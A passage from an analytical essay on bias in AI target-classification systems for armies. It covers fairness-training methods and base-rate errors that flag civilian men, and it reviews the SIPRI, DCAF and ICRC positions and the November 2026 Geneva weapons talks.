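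A more elaborate method from August 2026 also depends heavily on this step. *ProME* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) splits the training examples in half by how well each fits its class, and penalises the network for doing better on one half than on the other. It then retrains the last layer on held-out data with group labels. Worst-group accuracy averaged 87.0 per cent over three benchmarks, compared with 83.9 per cent for the best rival method that used the same labels, although the rivals' figures came from their own papers.

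In one comparison, Wang and colleagues' way of splitting the data raised worst-group accuracy from 69.0 to 78.9 per cent before they retrained the last layer. After retraining, both versions scored about 90 per cent. On a benchmark of toxic online comments, the full method reached 78.7 per cent in the worst group, so it still misclassified about one in five of that group's comments.

An error rate that counts as good on a benchmark can still produce a list made up mostly of civilians when fighters are rare. Suppose a classifier correctly identifies 92 per cent of fighters and 92 per cent of civilians among men aged 16 to 45 in the example town. It will flag 902 fighters and 1,922 civilians, so fewer than a third of the men it flags will be fighters.

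### Requiring evidence of conduct

Even a perfectly trained model would use a real difference between groups, so besides training the model better, an army may need a rule against treating anyone as a suspect without evidence of what that person did.

The condition helps only if the evidence is strong. A rule that accepted a sighting of a weapon-like object as evidence of conduct would formally satisfy the condition but still put thousands of the example town's civilians on the list.

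A system can also decline to score people about whom it has little evidence, rather than rely on the group average as Phelps's formula does. It would report that it has no basis for scoring an unknown young man, instead of giving him a score of 3.9 per cent. This would be closer to the legal presumption that a person is a civilian in case of doubt.

Refusing to score a person because there is too little information about their conduct is different from refusing because the model's confidence is low. A classifier in the example town can be more than 99.9 per cent confident that a woman is a civilian based only on her age and sex. A rule based on confidence would allow that score. The designers would instead have to measure how much information the system has about a person's conduct and decide how much is enough. Officers could also undermine the safeguard by treating "no score" as suspicious.

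### When accuracy falls

These remedies can lower a classifier's overall accuracy, which an army may object to, without making it worse at telling which men have fought. In the example town, removing age and sex from the combined model lowers its AUC from 0.91 to 0.65, but its AUC among men aged 16 to 45 was already 0.65. The model loses only its ability to tell these men from women, children and the old, which was never evidence that any particular man had fought.

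If accuracy collapses once demography is held fixed, the system probably had little evidence of hostility to begin with. Within-group accuracy is the best check on this, because overall accuracy can fall after retraining for other reasons. The remedy may have removed useful evidence that was correlated with sex, or left too few examples to learn from. The original network may also have failed to learn evidence that was in the data, and Hill and colleagues note that retraining the last layer succeeds only if that network learned the real features as well as the shortcut. A failed repair therefore can't show which of these happened, but it gives an army no reason to trust the unrepaired model's classifications of individual men.

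The harder objection concerns the people whom age and sex protect. The table shows whom three rules would flag in the example town.

| Rule | Fighters | Civilian men aged 16 to 45 | Other civilians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapon-like sighting, men aged 16 to 45 only | 588 | 7,206 | 0 |
| Weapon-like sighting, anyone | 600 | 7,206 | 22,494 |
| Film of a rocket launch, anyone | 100 | Fewer than 1 | Fewer than 1 |

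Dropping age and sex from the sighting rule makes the error rates equal, at 30 per cent, but only by endangering more women, children and older men. It doesn't spare any civilian men. This would be an improvement only if equal error rates were all that mattered.

The aim is to harm fewer civilians, and equality matters as a sign of whether the army holds everyone to a proper standard of evidence. Requiring the film also makes the error rates equal, but at one in 100,000. Calls to reduce bias are reasonable if they mean giving men the protection that women already have.

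Counting civilian deaths is not enough either. By that measure, the rule limited to men looks much better than the rule for everyone, although more than nine in ten of the men it flags are civilians. A flagged man can fairly complain that the evidence against him is too weak, even if treating women worse would not help him.

The stricter rule misses 900 of the town's 1,000 fighters, some of whom may go on to kill soldiers or civilians whom the army has a duty to protect. That risk is a reason to look for better evidence about them, for example by watching places where attacks begin or questioning people the army has captured, but it doesn't make a weak sighting stronger evidence that someone is a fighter.

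### Whether age and sex may be part of a target profile

The law of war has no rule that mentions bias. The main legal study of the subject is SIPRI's August 2025 report, which drew on interviews and a workshop with 15 experts from government, industry, universities, civil society and the ICRC. It covers autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action, and decision-support systems, which give people information or recommendations. A target classifier whose results go to an officer is a decision-support system.

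The experts disagreed about target profiles, the descriptions an army uses to recognise a lawful target. Some argued that very general profiles are hard to reconcile with the principle of distinction, which requires an army to judge each person's status in context. Others said the law gives armies "broad discretion" to choose their criteria. The second view has some merit, because no treaty requires an army to ignore age or sex, and a description of a wanted man will normally include both.

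SIPRI does set a limit to that discretion. Using an unreasonable criterion that leads to foreseeable and systematic errors may violate the law. SIPRI also considers stereotypes unlikely to be sufficient on their own. Age and sex can therefore help identify a particular suspect, but there is very little room for treating them as the reason he is a suspect. Heller had reached a similar conclusion about the signature "military-aged male in an area of terrorist activity". In the example town, errors from relying on age and sex are foreseeable because 96 per cent of the men in the age band are civilians.

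SIPRI defines bias as an unintended inclination against a group. If a commander deliberately puts "adult male" into a profile, that is not bias under this definition, but the men who match the profile face the same danger. The rules on who may be attacked apply whether the inclination is intended or not.

### Whether the ban on adverse distinction covers attacks

The law of war also prohibits "adverse distinction", which means treating people worse because of race, religion, sex or a similar characteristic. The rule clearly protects people in a warring party's custody, such as prisoners. Lawyers disagree about whether it also applies to choosing whom to attack.

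The argument against applying the rule to targeting is that it concerns the treatment of people in a party's power, and that the part of the 1977 treaty that covers methods of warfare doesn't mention it. Some states and experts have said that the rule does cover targeting. They rely on a customary rule against adverse distinction in applying the law of war as a whole, and SIPRI cites French and Canadian military manuals among those that recognise this customary rule.

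If it does apply, lawyers would have to decide when a distinction is arbitrary. SIPRI borrows a test from human rights law. Under this test, a distinction is arbitrary if it disadvantages people compared with others in a relevantly similar situation, is based on a characteristic such as gender, race or age, and lacks an objective and reasonable justification.

Suppose cameras film a man and a woman carrying identical hoes, and the army treats only the man as a target. He is worse off because of his sex. The army would reply that their situations are not similar, because men in the town are far more likely to be fighters, and that the statistics give it an objective justification for treating them differently. The statistics might make it reasonable to look at him more closely, but hardly to attack him on a 7.5 per cent chance that he is a fighter.

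The answer may matter less for that man than it seems, because the presumption that he is a civilian already protects him. The ban would add more protection when each strike looks defensible alone but an army consistently accepts weaker evidence against men. Lawyers could then object to the pattern. SIPRI argues that even if the ban does not apply, armies must try to prevent discriminatory effects, because they have to take constant care to spare civilians.

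### What feasible precautions demand

The duty to take precautions is the firmest legal basis for dealing with bias. An army must do everything feasible to verify that a target is lawful, and must cancel an attack if it becomes clear that the target is not. According to SIPRI, the duty arguably begins when the system is being designed, and a negligent failure may be enough to breach it, without proof that the army meant to harm civilians.

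Checking that a target is male would not meet this standard if being male were also the main reason for his score. SIPRI says that users breach the duty of precaution if they act on a flawed recommendation without considering bias or further verifying the recommendation. It recommends several layers of verification and cross-checking with other sources. Those sources are of little use unless they are independent of age and sex.

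An army might prefer not to test its classifier, since a bad result would make later errors foreseeable. A negligence standard weakens this incentive, because refusing to run a practicable test may be a failure to take care. It is still unsettled how much testing the law requires and how certain an officer must be. Bruun and Bo argue that measures against bias may be legally required rather than just good practice, but they leave states to work out the details.

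SIPRI's other recommendations also have difficulties. Collecting more representative data may require more surveillance of civilians. Giving officers information about the training data could help them find loose labels, although some of the experts doubted that anyone could adequately audit a complex learned model. Some government representatives said they would never buy a system without access to its training data.

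### Precision, limits and prohibition

Militaries and their suppliers expect AI to make attacks more precise, and some uses could. DCAF's *Operationalising IHL in AI-Enabled and Autonomous Military Systems* (2026) reports on a meeting of 36 experts that DCAF, a Geneva centre on the governance of armed forces and police, held in March. The experts thought AI might help armies detect civilians near a target, choose less destructive weapons and investigate harm after a strike. They cited Ukraine's DELTA system, which collects information on civilian movements and distinguishes adults from children so that aid can meet children's needs.

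Data on age can protect people in a use like this, but the same data could put others at risk if an army assumed that every adult man near a target was a fighter. Claims about precision should therefore specify the task, because software that estimates a bomb's blast very well may still be poor at identifying civilians.

DCAF's participants also warned that AI could systematically over-identify men as combatants. They proposed better data, legal reviews and training, and possibly restrictions in crowded cities and in civil wars, where fighters are hard to recognise. But according to the report, nobody has yet presented evidence that the measures needed to comply with the law are possible. The report and SIPRI did not reach their shared conclusions fully independently, since Bruun took part in the DCAF meeting.

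Most of the experts SIPRI consulted would go further and limit autonomous weapons to attacking objects that are military by nature, which excludes people. The ICRC has recommended since 2021 that states prohibit autonomous weapons designed or used to attack people. In *Autonomous weapons* (2026), it urged states to act now to preserve meaningful human control over the use of force. With a prohibition, states would not need to prove that a machine can distinguish a fighter from a civilian. Opponents can object that a prohibition would also rule out a future system that made fewer mistakes than soldiers, but they would first have to show that such a system exists.

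Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, wants a treaty that bans some autonomous weapons and keeps the use of force under human control. Some campaigners also distrust efforts to remove bias. DCAF's report acknowledges the concern that applying gender safeguards to these weapons may make them seem legitimate when many people want them banned. The concern is fair, because a classifier with equal error rates across groups could still get people killed on poor evidence. But armies already use decision-support systems, and refusing to test them would not help the people they score.

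### What states agreed in November 2026

States discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva in November 2026, at a review conference of the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The convention's 128 parties could not agree on a mandate to negotiate binding rules (Ziegler, 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*). Halfway through the conference, Stop Killer Robots had counted a large majority in favour of such rules (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*), but the convention works by consensus, so a majority was not enough.

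*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that Russia rejected the word "negotiate" in the final report. The parties instead agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", without settling its content or legal status. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) also attributes the outcome to American and Russian opposition. The decision leaves open whether any future instrument will require states to test for bias.

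Several governments had asked for more. Austria, Canada, Germany, Mexico and five other states warned in a 2024 joint paper that "data-based systems reproduce existing inequalities", and Ireland has called for positive obligations on bias. The United Kingdom's 2022 policy on military AI recognises that skewed data can lead to discriminatory outcomes. SIPRI also lists the Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomy in weapons among the documents that address the issue. A government can therefore oppose a treaty mandate and still accept that bias is a problem, although a national policy is easier to change than a treaty.

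Even a strong treaty on autonomous weapons might not cover a system like Lavender. According to its users, an officer approved each name, so the system did not select and attack people by itself. That approval could determine which rules applied, even if it was a formality that made little difference to the person on the list.
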